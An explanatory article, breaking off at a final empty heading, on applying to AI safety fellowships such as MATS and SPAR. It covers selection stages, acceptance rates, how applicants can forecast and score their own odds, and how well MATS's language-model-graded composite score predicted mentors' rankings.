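# What applying to AI safety fellowships tells a self-taught applicant

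## The programmes, their selection stages and what an applicant gets to see

AI safety fellowships are short research programmes in which newcomers work on a project under a more experienced researcher, usually for two to five months. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and alignment research is the part concerned with getting such systems to pursue the aims people intend. The fellowships have become a regular way into the field. MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the largest, reports that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Applicants do not need a conventional career. MATS wrote when announcing its Winter 2027 round that it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook".

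Someone who has learned alignment research from papers and their own projects doesn't have a supervisor, as a doctoral student does, to read drafts and say when the work is good enough for the next step. An application is one of the few times a stranger with some standing in the field may compare their work with other people's. Applying also takes little time. MATS estimated one to two hours for the general application to its Summer 2026 programme. The result has consequences, unlike a friendly comment on a blog post, so applicants may read an offer as a sign that they are ready and a rejection as a sign that they are not ready yet.

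Whether that reading is sound depends on calibration, meaning how well a person's estimate of their readiness or chance of success matches what happens. Suppose a learner applies to ten programmes over two years and estimates her chance of an offer at 30 per cent each time. Three offers would suggest good calibration, and none would suggest she had overrated her chances. She could learn very little from a single rejection, because someone whose chance really is 30 per cent gets rejected seven times in ten.

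An applicant may be able to do the research and still have poor odds of getting in because the programme has few places. The result directly tests her estimate of those odds, but it tests her estimate of her readiness only as far as the selectors pick the readiest people, which depends on who reads the application and what they want from it.

### The programmes and who decides in each

MATS stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. It is full-time, funded and mostly in person. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the Winter 2027 programme runs for twelve weeks from 19 January, at 40 hours a week, in Berkeley and London, with a stipend of $19,200 plus travel, housing and weekday meals. MATS considers remote or part-time places case by case. The length varies a little between rounds, and MATS set the Autumn 2026 (11.0) programme at ten weeks. MATS groups its research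 into tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical work, theory or policy. Each track contains several streams, each run by one mentor or mentor team with its own research agenda. Admission depends on both a central evaluation and the streams' own decisions.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. Its Spring 2026 round ran from February to May with more than 130 projects. SPAR told applicants to expect 5 to 20 hours of work a week and required no earlier research experience. It promises mentors that they "make all the decisions", from the application questions to whom they accept, and they may turn everyone down. SPAR staff help screen applicants if a mentor needs it. SPAR tells applicants that mentors use their own criteria, so two projects in the same round can judge the same person by different standards. Mentors also review applications as they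 arrive, and popular projects fill up fast, so an applicant can lose a place just by applying late.

AI Safety Camp is an online programme of about three months in which teams form around projects the organisers have already approved. The eleventh edition, scheduled for January to April 2026, took applications from prospective team members until late November. When AI Safety Camp invited people to lead projects in that edition, it had no money for stipends.

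At AI Safety Camp, project leads choose the participants. In *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, the organisers say that leads pick the promising applications, hold interviews in December and make the final selection. The ninth camp, in 2024, had 159 participants and only two staff, so there was hardly anyone else to do the selecting. For that edition, AI Safety Camp advised applicants to write with the lead of their favourite project in mind, and the organisers stepped in only where a project drew an overwhelming number of applications. An earlier call, *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, listed relevant skills, understanding and commitment as criteria, which leaves a great deal to the individual lead's judgement.

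The people who select applicants also differ in seniority. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late PhD student or a former MATS fellow. AI Safety Camp accepts people as leads for research projects if they have completed one year of a PhD or one similar programme. A self-taught applicant who wants an expert's verdict may therefore get the opinion of someone a few years ahead. That opinion can still be worth having, but it is about who would be useful on one project. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), written after months of mostly unsuccessful applications, describes fellowship projects as more like a bet than a menu. A mentor wants people who can help the project succeed, and may pass over a good researcher who cannot.

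Several similar programmes recruit from the same pool:

- The Pivotal Research Fellowship is a nine-week programme in person in London, for which Pivotal Research puts shortlisted candidates through a video interview, a mentor-specific work task and a personal interview.
- The Anthropic Fellows Program offers four months of paid, full-time work under researchers at the AI company Anthropic, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*.
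- The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 with a monthly stipend, in Berkeley or remotely, and requires letters of reference, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reported.
- GovAI, a research organisation concerned with AI governance, runs seasonal fellowships around a supervised governance project, the latest of them described in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

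### How MATS selected its Summer 2026 cohort

Of these programmes, only MATS has a detailed account of its inner workings in circulation. That account, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), is an unsigned analysis dated 10 May that covers five cohorts and focuses on Summer 2026 (10.0). About 2,200 people applied to that round, which had three selection stages, and about 120 received offers.

In stage 1, applicants described their background, experience and motivation and picked their tracks. A large language model then screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum bar. It also gave a recommendation for each pairing of an applicant with a stream, on a four-step scale from "Strong advance" to "Strong reject". The streams could see these recommendations in stage 3 but made their own decisions (*A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, one of the analysis's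 31 parts).

In stage 2, a language model graded the remaining applications against rubrics (written scoring guides). For the empirical track, by far the most popular, the grades fed into a single composite score covering research skills, technical execution and soft skills. Roughly the top 600 advanced to stage 3. MATS also collected other information, including a coding test, a test of research taste (judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing) and a measure of earlier engagement with AI safety. *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* compares all of these with the composite. Some applicants who missed the composite cutoff still reached stage 3 through three special routes, which *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* examines.

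In stage 3, applicants chose streams, and each stream reviewed its own applicants and drew up a ranked list. Those near the top got offers, and those lower down went on the waitlist. An applicant counts as "ranked" if at least one stream listed them. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* treats being ranked as a better sign of the selectors' approval than an offer, because cohort size limits the number of offers. A looser category, "engaged", covers anyone a stream ranked or invited to a work test or interview.

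According to this account, mentors became involved only at stage 3, though one of them, Neel Nanda, ran his own admissions in parallel. Applicants who dropped out earlier had received a language model's assessment of their materials, which falls short of the expert assessment a self-taught applicant wanted.

This arrangement was new in Summer 2026. Before that, each stream reviewed its own applicants, with some central review added in the previous round. The older system could give an applicant many signals. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a 2024 application that led to interviews with twelve mentors and acceptances from five, which the applicant later learned was unusual.

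MATS has since changed the process again. For Autumn 2026, it placed standardised assessments at the start of stage 2 for certain tracks, before applications to streams. For Winter 2027, the general application includes a 20-minute reasoning test. Empirical applicants who advance then take one or two assessments before choosing streams, while those in every other track go straight to choosing streams. Mentors rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and a matching procedure uses both rankings to produce a single offer. MATS does not state on its application page for that round whether a language model still grades the materials or whether a composite score still decides who advances. Figures from Summer 2026 are therefore a guide to later rounds only where the steps have stayed the same.

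### What the applicant sees

An applicant sees only a few events: a notice that they have reached the next stage, an invitation to a test, an invitation to an interview, and finally an offer, a waitlist place or a rejection. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by someone who won a place for Autumn 2026, shows how little this tells an applicant. The author heard after a week that they had passed stage 1. They learned that they had scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, but had to search Reddit comments to find out that this seemed to be near the bottom of the range. Nobody told them their score on the research-taste test. They then heard nothing for several weeks, which they took for a bad sign, before the stream run by OpenAI's safety team invited them to an interview. The offer followed within days. The other eight streams they had applied to rejected them, and the author reports no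 reasons from any of them.

This applicant guessed wrong twice, about the coding score and about the silence. This is only one case, and the applicant succeeded; people who fail are less likely to write up the experience with advice for others. Still, it shows that what applicants see can be a poor guide to their standing.

MATS has much more information that applicants don't see. The Summer 2026 data contain the composite score, the language model's recommendation for each stream and the streams' own lists. They also contain a score from Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, and according to the analysis, selection implicitly penalised applicants whose materials scored high on it. Referees answer MATS directly on a form. In its published descriptions of the process, MATS does not offer applicants any of this material, though in the Winter 2027 round those who reach stage 2 can see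 their application's status on a dashboard. Without a score or a reason, rejected applicants cannot tell whether they missed the cut narrowly or by a wide margin.

In 2024, an applicant accepted by five streams could see all five acceptances. Under the matching procedure, an applicant who receives one offer may not learn how many other streams, if any, also wanted to accept them.

The selection process is simpler at SPAR and AI Safety Camp, but applicants do not necessarily see more of it. Under an older SPAR guide for mentors, the mentors themselves contact candidates about interviews and acceptances. At AI Safety Camp, the project lead emails the interview invitation, which at least means that a particular person read the application and was interested.

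### Where the MATS data come from

Much of the evidence on MATS comes from the unsigned analysis, which appears to have been written inside the organisation. It draws on individual applications, mentors' ratings of fellows and an alumni survey, none of which an outsider would normally hold, and it recommends changes for the Autumn 2026 round. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives the same figures of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. But the analysis sits on a separate site from MATS's, has not been peer reviewed, and no statement by MATS acknowledging or disowning it has come to light. It is best treated as a leaked or loosely shared working document, not an official publication.

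A language model probably wrote part of it. The methodology notes mention "project memory" and a file named CLAUDE.md, the standard name for the instructions users give Anthropic's coding assistant. This may explain why the summaries sometimes contradict the tables beside them, though it doesn't mean the calculations are wrong.

Three of the contradictions between text and tables are easy to check. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports in its text that about 30 per cent of those who entered stage 3 were ranked, but its table shows 189 of 804, or 23.5 per cent. *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that roughly 60 to 70 per cent of applicants in the top tenth of composite scores were ranked. That would be at least 100 people, but its table shows only about 97 ranked in the entire top fifth. The text also states that the lower three fifths "essentially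 never" reached stage 3, but the table shows that between 16 and 31 per cent of them did.

Definitions also vary. The number of empirical applicants who reached stage 3 is 638 if it is based on the furthest stage on record, and 791 if it includes everyone with a list of chosen streams.

Where the prose and a table disagree, the table is more reliable, since it presumably came straight from the data and can be checked against other tables. But tables can also be wrong, and the notes record a software fault that would have left the "ranked" column empty without warning if nobody had caught it.

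### AUC, rank correlation and R²

The analysis uses three statistics. One of them, AUC, measures how well a score separates selected applicants from unselected ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen selected applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unselected one. Suppose two selected applicants scored 3.1 and 2.4, and three unselected ones scored 2.8, 2.0 and 1.5. There are six ways to pair a selected applicant with an unselected one, and the selected applicant has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

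The composite score separates applicants ranked by a stream from the rest with an AUC of 0.82 across all empirical applicants, but that pool includes people whose composite kept them from reaching the streams. Among applicants who reached stage 3, the AUC is 0.68, so in about two out of three pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one had the higher composite. Neither AUC is an applicant's probability of admission.

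Rank correlation, in the version named after the psychologist Charles Spearman, measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for identical through 0 for unrelated to −1 for exactly reversed. With no ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of people and d is the gap between a person's two positions. If the composite orders four applicants 1, 2, 3, 4 and a stream places the same four people 2nd, 1st, 4th and 3rd, every gap is one place, the squared gaps add up to 4, and ρ is 0.6. A low value has more than one possible explanation. As *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* points out, a stream whose list bears no relation to the composite may have noticed something that the composite misses, or it may be ranking on noise.

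R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of predictors accounts for in the data. The most important outcome here is the mentor evaluation, the rating a mentor gives a fellow during the programme. An R² of 0 would mean that using the application was no more accurate than giving every fellow the average rating, and an R² of 1 would mean that it reproduced every rating exactly. In *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, the values for the three cohorts before Summer 2026 are 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26. According to the headline above them, application features explain less than 25 per cent of the variance, but that is true of only one of the three cohorts. The headline may refer to the average, which is about 23 per cent. Each cohort has only 37 to 58 fellows, and a model with several predictors can fit chance patterns in a group that small, so even the higher values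 may overstate how much the application explains.

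## Acceptance rates and how to estimate your own odds

An acceptance rate is the number of offers divided by the number of applications, but programmes count applications at different stages. Some count everyone who submitted a first form, while others count only the people who finished every part. One round can therefore have several correct acceptance rates, and an applicant who starts from the wrong one may misjudge her odds by a factor of nearly three, even before adjusting for her own strengths.

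### How MATS's acceptance rate has changed

MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in Summer 2022, its first programme with open applications. In Summer 2025 (8.0), it accepted 4.3 per cent of those who entered the first stage, or about 7 per cent of those who completed all the stages. These figures come from a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, under the post *AI safety undervalues founders*. The commenter is almost certainly Ryan Kidd, who co-founded MATS and now runs it. The comment mentions "our mentor acceptance rate", and other people in the thread address the poster as Ryan. Jacob Haimes, who interviewed Kidd for the podcast *Into AI Safety*, lists both the post and a comment "with 2025 MATS program details" among Kidd's writings. The figures therefore probably come from the head of the programme, but he gave them informally and without the underlying counts.

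In an older comment, Kidd put the rate at about 15 per cent without naming the round. MATS tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4 to 7 per cent, but doesn't give a denominator. The two ends of that range match the two Summer 2025 figures, so the range may come from counting one round in two ways rather than from variation between rounds.

In Summer 2026, MATS made offers to 5.7 per cent of applicants, which is a rise from 4.3 per cent or a fall from 7 per cent, depending on which Summer 2025 rate is used. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS data, counts 1,454 completed applications for Summer 2025 and 2,210 for Summer 2026 (2,203 without duplicates). Although that is an increase of about half, the first stage may have drawn no more people in 2026 than in 2025. If 7 per cent of the 1,454 people got in, MATS took about 100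 fellows, and 100 fellows at 4.3 per cent implies more than 2,300 people at the first stage in 2025.

The meaning of "completed" may have changed instead. Applicants under the older system had to submit stream applications as well as the general one, whereas most Summer 2026 applicants never reached the stage of choosing streams. If that explains the jump, 4.3 per cent is the fairer comparison and the odds improved slightly. This is a guess, because the analysis does not define "completed".

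### The Summer 2026 round, stage by stage

The fullest counts for any round are in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, another part of the analysis. The last column below shows offers divided by applications.

| Track selected | Applied | Passed stage 1 | Reached stream review | Ranked | Offered | Offers ÷ applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2,203 | 1,991 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 5.7% |
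| Empirical | 1,683 | 1,592 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 600 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 402 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 341 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 214 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

On average, applicants had a 5.7 per cent chance of an offer when they applied and a 6.3 per cent chance once they had passed stage 1. The chance rose to 15.7 per cent for those who reached stream review and 67 per cent for those ranked by at least one stream. Stage 1 removed only a tenth of applicants, but the cut before stream review removed another 1,187, about 60 per cent of those left. Of the 804 who remained, 519 received a ranking, a work test or an interview from at least one stream.

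The track rows overlap because applicants could select several tracks. The five rows add up to 3,465 applications and 186 offers, but only 2,203 people applied and MATS made only 126 offers. An offer to someone who selected both Theory and Empirical counts in both rows, even if that person joined an empirical stream, so 5.2 per cent is not the chance of getting a theory place.

Subtracting the Empirical row from the total gives two groups that don't overlap. Of the 520 applicants who did not select Empirical, 19 (3.7 per cent) got offers, compared with 6.4 per cent of those who did. Streams ranked similar shares of both groups, 8.1 per cent of those who did not select Empirical and 8.7 per cent of those who did. Among ranked applicants, however, 73 per cent of those who had selected Empirical got an offer, compared with 19 of the 42 (45 per cent) who had not. The group of 42 is small, but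 the pattern suggests that the other tracks were harder to enter mainly because they had fewer places for the people their streams wanted.

In the table, Compute Infrastructure has a lower pass-through rate than Empirical at every stage, and Theory has a higher one only in the step from stream review to being ranked. The commentary beside the table is wrong that both tracks have higher rates than Empirical at most stages.

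### SPAR and the value of an extra application

People apply to individual projects at SPAR, so its figures have a different denominator again. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in Fall 2025, 13 per cent of people who applied to one or two projects got into at least one, compared with 20 per cent of those who applied to three to five and 33 per cent of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR recommends applying to as many as time and energy allow.

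The rates rise more slowly than they would if each application were a fresh draw. If every application succeeds with chance p, independently of the others, the chance P of at least one success in n applications is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

SPAR does not give the average number of applications per person in each group. If the averages were 1.5, 4 and 8, the chance of success per application would be 8.9, 5.4 and 4.9 per cent respectively. If the first group's 8.9 per cent had applied to everyone, 31 per cent of the middle group and 52 per cent of the last group would have found a place. Slightly different averages could reverse the order of the last two groups, but the drop after the first group is harder to attribute to the choice of averages.

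Part of the explanation is probably that one person's results are correlated. Every mentor sees the same CV and general answers, so whatever put off the first may put off the rest. Suppose one applicant in three has a 25 per cent chance with any mentor and the other two have no chance. With the same stand-in averages, 12, 23 and 30 per cent of the three groups would find a place. That is close to SPAR's real figures, even though the example assumes that people who apply to more mentors don't send weaker applications.

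The groups may also contain different kinds of people. Someone who applies to a single project may have chosen it because it fits her exactly. Someone who applies to eight is likely to include projects that suit her less, and she has less time for each application.

For the same reasons, the figures do not show how much a particular applicant would gain by sending more applications. People who send eight may be keener or better prepared, and might have done better than average with only two. They may instead be weaker candidates trying to improve their odds, in which case the real benefit is larger than it looks. SPAR could find out by encouraging a random half of its applicants to apply more widely and comparing the results. Sending several applications is sensible, since an extra one can hardly hurt unless it takes time from a better one, but the figures are no reason to expect that doing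 so will raise an applicant's own chance from 13 to 33 per cent.

Which projects an applicant chooses may matter as much as how many. SPAR's most popular project in Fall 2025 drew 249 applications and its least popular drew five. SPAR expected to take more than 200 people across some 80 projects, or about two and a half per project. If both projects had taken that many, an applicant's chance would have been about 1 in 100 at the most popular and 1 in 2 at the least popular. SPAR puts a badge on projects with few applications, though it warns that the badge attracts applicants.

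### Other programmes

Some of the remaining figures are estimates or rumours. Pivotal Research puts its own acceptance rate at roughly 3.5 per cent in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, and notes that the rate depends on how many people apply.

ERA runs a paid, in-person fellowship in Cambridge. A rejected applicant commenting on *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Winter 2026 Fellowship* had heard that there were more than 3,000 applications for 30 places, which would be an acceptance rate of about 1 per cent. A successful applicant, yeedrag (2025), also believed the rate was about 1 per cent in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*. They may have heard the same rumour, so their figures shouldn't count as independent. yeedrag also gives 18 per cent for SPAR's Fall 2025 round, without a source, and had heard 8 per cent for MATS's Winter 2026 (9.0)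 round. Eight per cent of that round's 1,296 completed applications would be about 104 people, which is plausible.

AI Safety Camp's report on its 2024 edition does not include the number of applicants. Its later fundraising appeal refers readers to statistics on earlier editions, so acceptance rates for some of those may be public.

No applicant or offer counts have been found for MATS's two latest rounds. MATS gave neither when it announced the Autumn 2026 programme, and the unsigned analysis predicted only that at least as many people would apply as in the summer.

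| Programme and round | Acceptance rate | Denominator | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Summer 2022 | 33% | Applicants, stage not stated | Kidd's comment |
| MATS, Summer 2025 | 4.3% | First-stage applicants | Kidd's comment |
| MATS, Summer 2025 | about 7% | Applicants who completed all stages | Kidd's comment |
| MATS, Winter 2026 | about 8% | Not stated | Hearsay, yeedrag |
| MATS, Summer 2026 | 5.7% | All 2,203 applicants | Unsigned analysis |
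| MATS, Summer 2026 | 15.7% | The 804 who reached stream review | Calculated from the unsigned analysis |
| MATS, Autumn 2026 | None found | – | – |
| MATS, Winter 2027 | None found | – | – |
| SPAR, Fall 2025 | 13% | People who sent 1–2 project applications | SPAR |
| SPAR, Fall 2025 | 20% | People who sent 3–5 | SPAR |
| SPAR, Fall 2025 | 33% | People who sent 6–10 | SPAR |
| SPAR, Fall 2025 | about 18% | Not stated | Unsourced, yeedrag |
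| Pivotal, round not stated | about 3.5% | Expected applications | Pivotal's estimate |
| ERA, Winter 2026 | about 1% | More than 3,000 applications | Hearsay, comment by an applicant |
| AI Safety Camp, 2024 | None found | – | 159 participants |

Acceptance rates may change from year to year. Kidd wrote in the LessWrong post that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year. If the number of places stayed fixed, that growth would cut a 5.7 per cent rate to 3.2 per cent within a year. But programmes have also added places. MATS now runs three programmes a year, and Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. In a reply under the Pivotal post, someone defending the calculator guesses that rates across AI safety programmes have stayed roughly constant for about two years.

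### What an application costs

MATS's estimate of one to two hours covers only the general application. In the Winter 2026 season, yeedrag spent 22 hours on MATS, with four on the general application, thirteen on stream applications, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, took 17.5 hours, including the same two hours on the coding test, whose score Astra and MATS shared. SPAR took nine hours. ERA took three and a half, including interviews, and ended in an offer. Neel Nanda's stream at MATS sets a work test of about 12 hours, which is longer than yeedrag's entire application to SPAR or ERA.

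Much of this work falls only on applicants who are doing well. Under the Summer 2026 process, 64 per cent of applicants never reached stream review, so they had no stream applications to write. By contrast, yeedrag applied under the older process and wrote theirs before knowing whether anyone was interested.

Whether applying is worth the time depends on the odds, and Pivotal's post offers a calculator for working this out. In its worked cases, the value of applying is the chance of a place times what the place would add, minus the cost of the time, plus £10 for what the applicant learns. In one case, an undergraduate has a 2 per cent chance of a place. The stipend is worth £7,500 to her and the experience £8,000, but she would give up £3,000 of other income, so a place adds £12,500. Two per cent of that is £250. Subtracting £80 for her time and adding the £10 makes applying worth £180.

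In another case, a professional puts her chance of getting a place at 10 per cent. She would give up £16,000 of income to take it, so a place would leave her only £1,500 better off. Applying takes three hours of her time, worth £180, and on average leaves her £20 worse off.

The undergraduate would break even at a chance of about 0.6 per cent, so it hardly matters whether her true chance is 1 or 5 per cent. The professional breaks even at about 11 per cent and needs a much better estimate. Both break-even figures depend on a value for the experience that each applicant has to make up, and Pivotal has an interest in receiving applications. A commenter who described themselves as demotivated objected that many people are already applying to as many things as they can manage, so this application would take the place of one with better odds. They also pointed out that a programme with thousands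 of applicants rarely gives feedback, which makes it doubtful that applicants should count even a small benefit from what they learn by applying.

### Making the forecast

A forecast should start from a base rate, which here means the acceptance rate of the most similar group that has one. That group should come from a recent round, of the same programme if possible, and the rate should be counted from the stage the applicant has reached. Someone applying to MATS's empirical track could start from 6.4 per cent, but someone who has applied before would need the rate for returning applicants.

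When a programme has no known acceptance rate, as with AI Safety Camp, the applicant has to use the rate of a similar programme. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts programmes by how ready an applicant should be, and puts AI Safety Camp on the same level as SPAR, Pivotal and ERA, with MATS a level above. The author placed the programmes with help from the AI model Claude and admits that the placements are partly a matter of feel. A commenter objected to grouping SPAR and AI Safety Camp with ERA, and suggested separating part-time unpaid programmes from full-time paid ones. The commenter's division is better for choosing a base rate, since SPAR accepts between 13 and 33 per cent of applicants while Pivotal and ERA seem to accept under 4 per cent. It would make SPAR the closest match for AI Safety Camp.

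ERA also appears to accept a smaller share of applicants than MATS, although it is one level lower on the grid. A low rate means many people applied for each place, and a short application form can cause that as easily as a high standard can. MATS rejected yeedrag, but ERA made an offer.

The next step is to adjust the base rate for fit, which is easy to do too generously. Pivotal advises applicants to look at past fellows, and says that an applicant who resembles some of them has a chance "likely considerably higher than the base rate". That follows only if people like her are less common among rejected applicants than among fellows. The adjustment multiplies the odds of success by the share of successful applicants who have a trait, divided by the share of unsuccessful applicants who have it. If 60 per cent of fellows and 40 per cent of rejected applicants had published research online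 before applying, the ratio would be 1.5. For an applicant who had published, a base rate of 6.4 per cent, or odds of 0.068 to 1, would become odds of 0.103 to 1, or a probability of 9.3 per cent.

Programmes publish profiles of their fellows but not of the people they reject, so the second share is usually a guess. The MATS analysis does break down whole applicant pools by education, but its percentages for Summer 2026 add up to only 75. Its text also calls the fall in the share of applicants with doctorates modest, but its table shows a drop from 28 to 8 per cent in one round.

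The demotivated reader also argued that chances are probably very uneven, with a few applicants likely to get in and most having almost no chance. If a tenth of MATS applicants had a 40 per cent chance each, the other nine tenths would average about 1.9 per cent. A typical applicant should then estimate their own odds as lower than the base rate, despite Pivotal's encouraging remark that readers of its post may well be above it.

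The Summer 2026 data give a rough check on high estimates. About 97 of the roughly 337 empirical applicants with composite scores in the top fifth were ranked. If 73 per cent of those ranked got offers, as in the track as a whole, then about one in five applicants in this top group got one. An applicant who puts her chance at 40 per cent is assuming she is well above average even within that group.

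Before applying, she should write down a probability for each stage, on the assumption that she has passed the one before. It has to be in writing because after a rejection it is easy to remember having expected one. For a process like that of Summer 2026, the applicant with the 9.3 per cent estimate might write:

- passes stage 1: 95 per cent
- then reaches stream review: 50 per cent
- then gets a work test, interview or ranking from at least one stream: 65 per cent
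- then gets an offer or a waitlist place: 40 per cent
- then gets an offer: 70 per cent

These multiply to 8.6 per cent, close enough to her overall estimate. If the product had been 25 per cent, she would have had to work out which of her numbers to doubt.

### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

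Suppose the applicant passes stage 1, reaches the streams, gets an interview and is then rejected without a waitlist place. Her last forecast drops out because its condition was never met. The other four give

(0.05² + 0.50² + 0.35² + 0.40²) / 4 = 0.134.

If she had copied the overall Summer 2026 rates for the same four steps (90.4, 40.4, 64.6 and 36.4 per cent), she would have scored 0.156. She did slightly better, almost entirely because she gave herself a higher chance of reaching the streams and then reached them, and one such success could easily be luck.

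The applicant should wait for a final result before scoring her forecast. SPAR emailed yeedrag a rejection from every project, and yeedrag got a place only after two mentors who had interviewed them wrote to ask what had happened. How much the result should change her next estimate is a separate question from how accurate her last one was.

Forecasting only offers is a poor way for an applicant to test her calibration because offers are so rare. If her true chance of an offer is 5.7 per cent every time, forecasting 5.7 per cent would give her a long-run Brier score of 0.054. Forecasting 1 per cent would give 0.056, and 15 per cent would give 0.062. Over a few applications, luck would affect her score far more than these differences in forecast.

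Counting offers has the same problem. Someone with a true chance of 10 per cent per application has a 35 per cent chance of getting no offers from ten independent applications. Ten rejections are therefore almost no evidence against a forecast of 10 per cent, though they would be strong evidence against a forecast of 30 per cent. Telling a true chance of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent with reasonable confidence would take about 150 applications. yeedrag's seven applications took about nine hours each on average, and at that rate 150 would take more than 1,300 hours. Even 150 might not be enough, because applications sent in the same season with the same CV aren't independent.

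Forecasting each stage gives her more data, since a single application can produce three or four forecasts, many of them closer to even odds. After half a dozen applications she might have twenty scored forecasts. Those are enough to reveal gross overconfidence, such as 80 per cent forecasts that come true a third of the time, but far too few to show whether her 50 per cent forecasts should have been 60 per cent.

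## How much of selection is noise

Even a perfectly calibrated applicant cannot predict decisions that depend partly on luck. How much they depend on luck varies with the meaning of "noise", which covers three problems that affect her differently.

Two reviewers looking for the same thing can still disagree about an applicant. If that happens often, rerunning the selection with other reviewers would produce a different list of fellows. Mentors can also want different skills. A rerun with the same mentors would then change little, but an applicant rejected by one stream might do well with another. Finally, selectors can agree on a score that has little to do with how people later perform. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of a conference that accepts papers by how many references they contain, where two committees would agree on every paper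 but still make bad choices.

The MATS data show a fair amount about what mentors want and something about whether applications predict performance, but almost nothing about how much reviewers disagree, because nobody is known to have assessed the same applicants twice for the same stream. The best measurements of reviewer disagreement come from an academic conference.

### The composite score

For the empirical track in Summer 2026, a language model's grades for research skills (RS), technical execution (TE) and soft skills (SS) went into one formula, which the unsigned MATS analysis gives as

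composite = 0.50 × RS + 0.35 × TE + 0.15 × SS.

Technical execution was itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50 per cent), software engineering (30 per cent) and mathematics (20 per cent). MATS also weighted research experience by its relevance to the streams an applicant had applied to, counting directly relevant research in full, research in an adjacent area at 85 per cent and research in a distant area at 60 per cent.

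Suppose an applicant gets 3 out of 4 for research, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical grade is 2.3. Her composite is 2.76 if her research is directly relevant and 2.16 if it is distant. That 0.6-point discount lowers her composite as much as falling from the top grade for soft skills to the bottom one would. Empirical applicants who reached stream review averaged 2.46, and those who did not averaged 1.78. A physicist with good papers could therefore miss the cut with the same research grade that would get an alignment researcher through.

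MATS chose the weights by judgement. *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* tests them on 480 applicants who reached stream review and had all five grades, 65 of whom were ranked. A statistical model fitted to the streams' decisions put more weight on research and mathematics, less on soft skills, and none on machine-learning engineering. Its AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.67 for both MATS's weights and equal weights. Even that small gain is probably overstated, since the model seems to have been tested on the same applicants used to fit it.

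No reweighting of these grades would therefore have matched the streams' choices much better, though an applicant who narrowly missed the cut might have passed under another reasonable formula. The remaining disagreement must come from the grades themselves, things they leave out, or the mentors.

### How well the composite predicted the streams' choices

The composite's AUC for being ranked drops from 0.82 in the whole empirical pool to 0.68 among the 791 applicants who reached stream review. The lower figure is the fairer test of whether mentors agreed with the score, because the other 892 applicants had no chance of being ranked, whatever their merits. Comparing those 892 with ranked applicants mostly tests whether MATS applied its own cutoff. The two AUCs together imply that it did, with the ranked applicant having the higher composite in about 93 per cent of those pairs.

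Even 0.68 may understate or overstate that agreement. The cutoff removed many low scorers, and the composite might have looked more accurate if streams had reviewed them too. But mentors may also have seen the composite as they chose, in which case part of the agreement comes from mentors following the score. *Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses* recommends showing reviewers another figure "alongside the composite", which suggests that they already had it.

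Splitting the empirical pool into fifths by composite score shows how much of the score's apparent power came from the cutoff. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Fifth, by composite | Applicants | Reached stream review | Ranked | Ranked, among those who reached review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 336 | 16.4% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Second | 337 | 29.7% | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| Middle | 337 | 31.2% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
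| Fourth | 335 | 57.9% | 8.4% | 14.4% |
| Highest | 338 | 99.7% | 28.7% | 28.8% |

Applicants in the highest-scoring fifth were about thirty times as likely to be ranked as those in the lowest. Among people who reached the streams, they were only about five times as likely. But the low scorers who reached the streams were not typical. Some got there by special routes, for instance because the language model rated them a good fit for a particular stream, so other low scorers might have done worse.

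The other information that MATS collected did not clearly improve the prediction. Adding a measure of how applicants prioritised the risks from AI raised the AUC by 0.03, and adding a count of their earlier involvement in AI safety did not raise it. Both results could be due to chance.

### The claim of a hard floor

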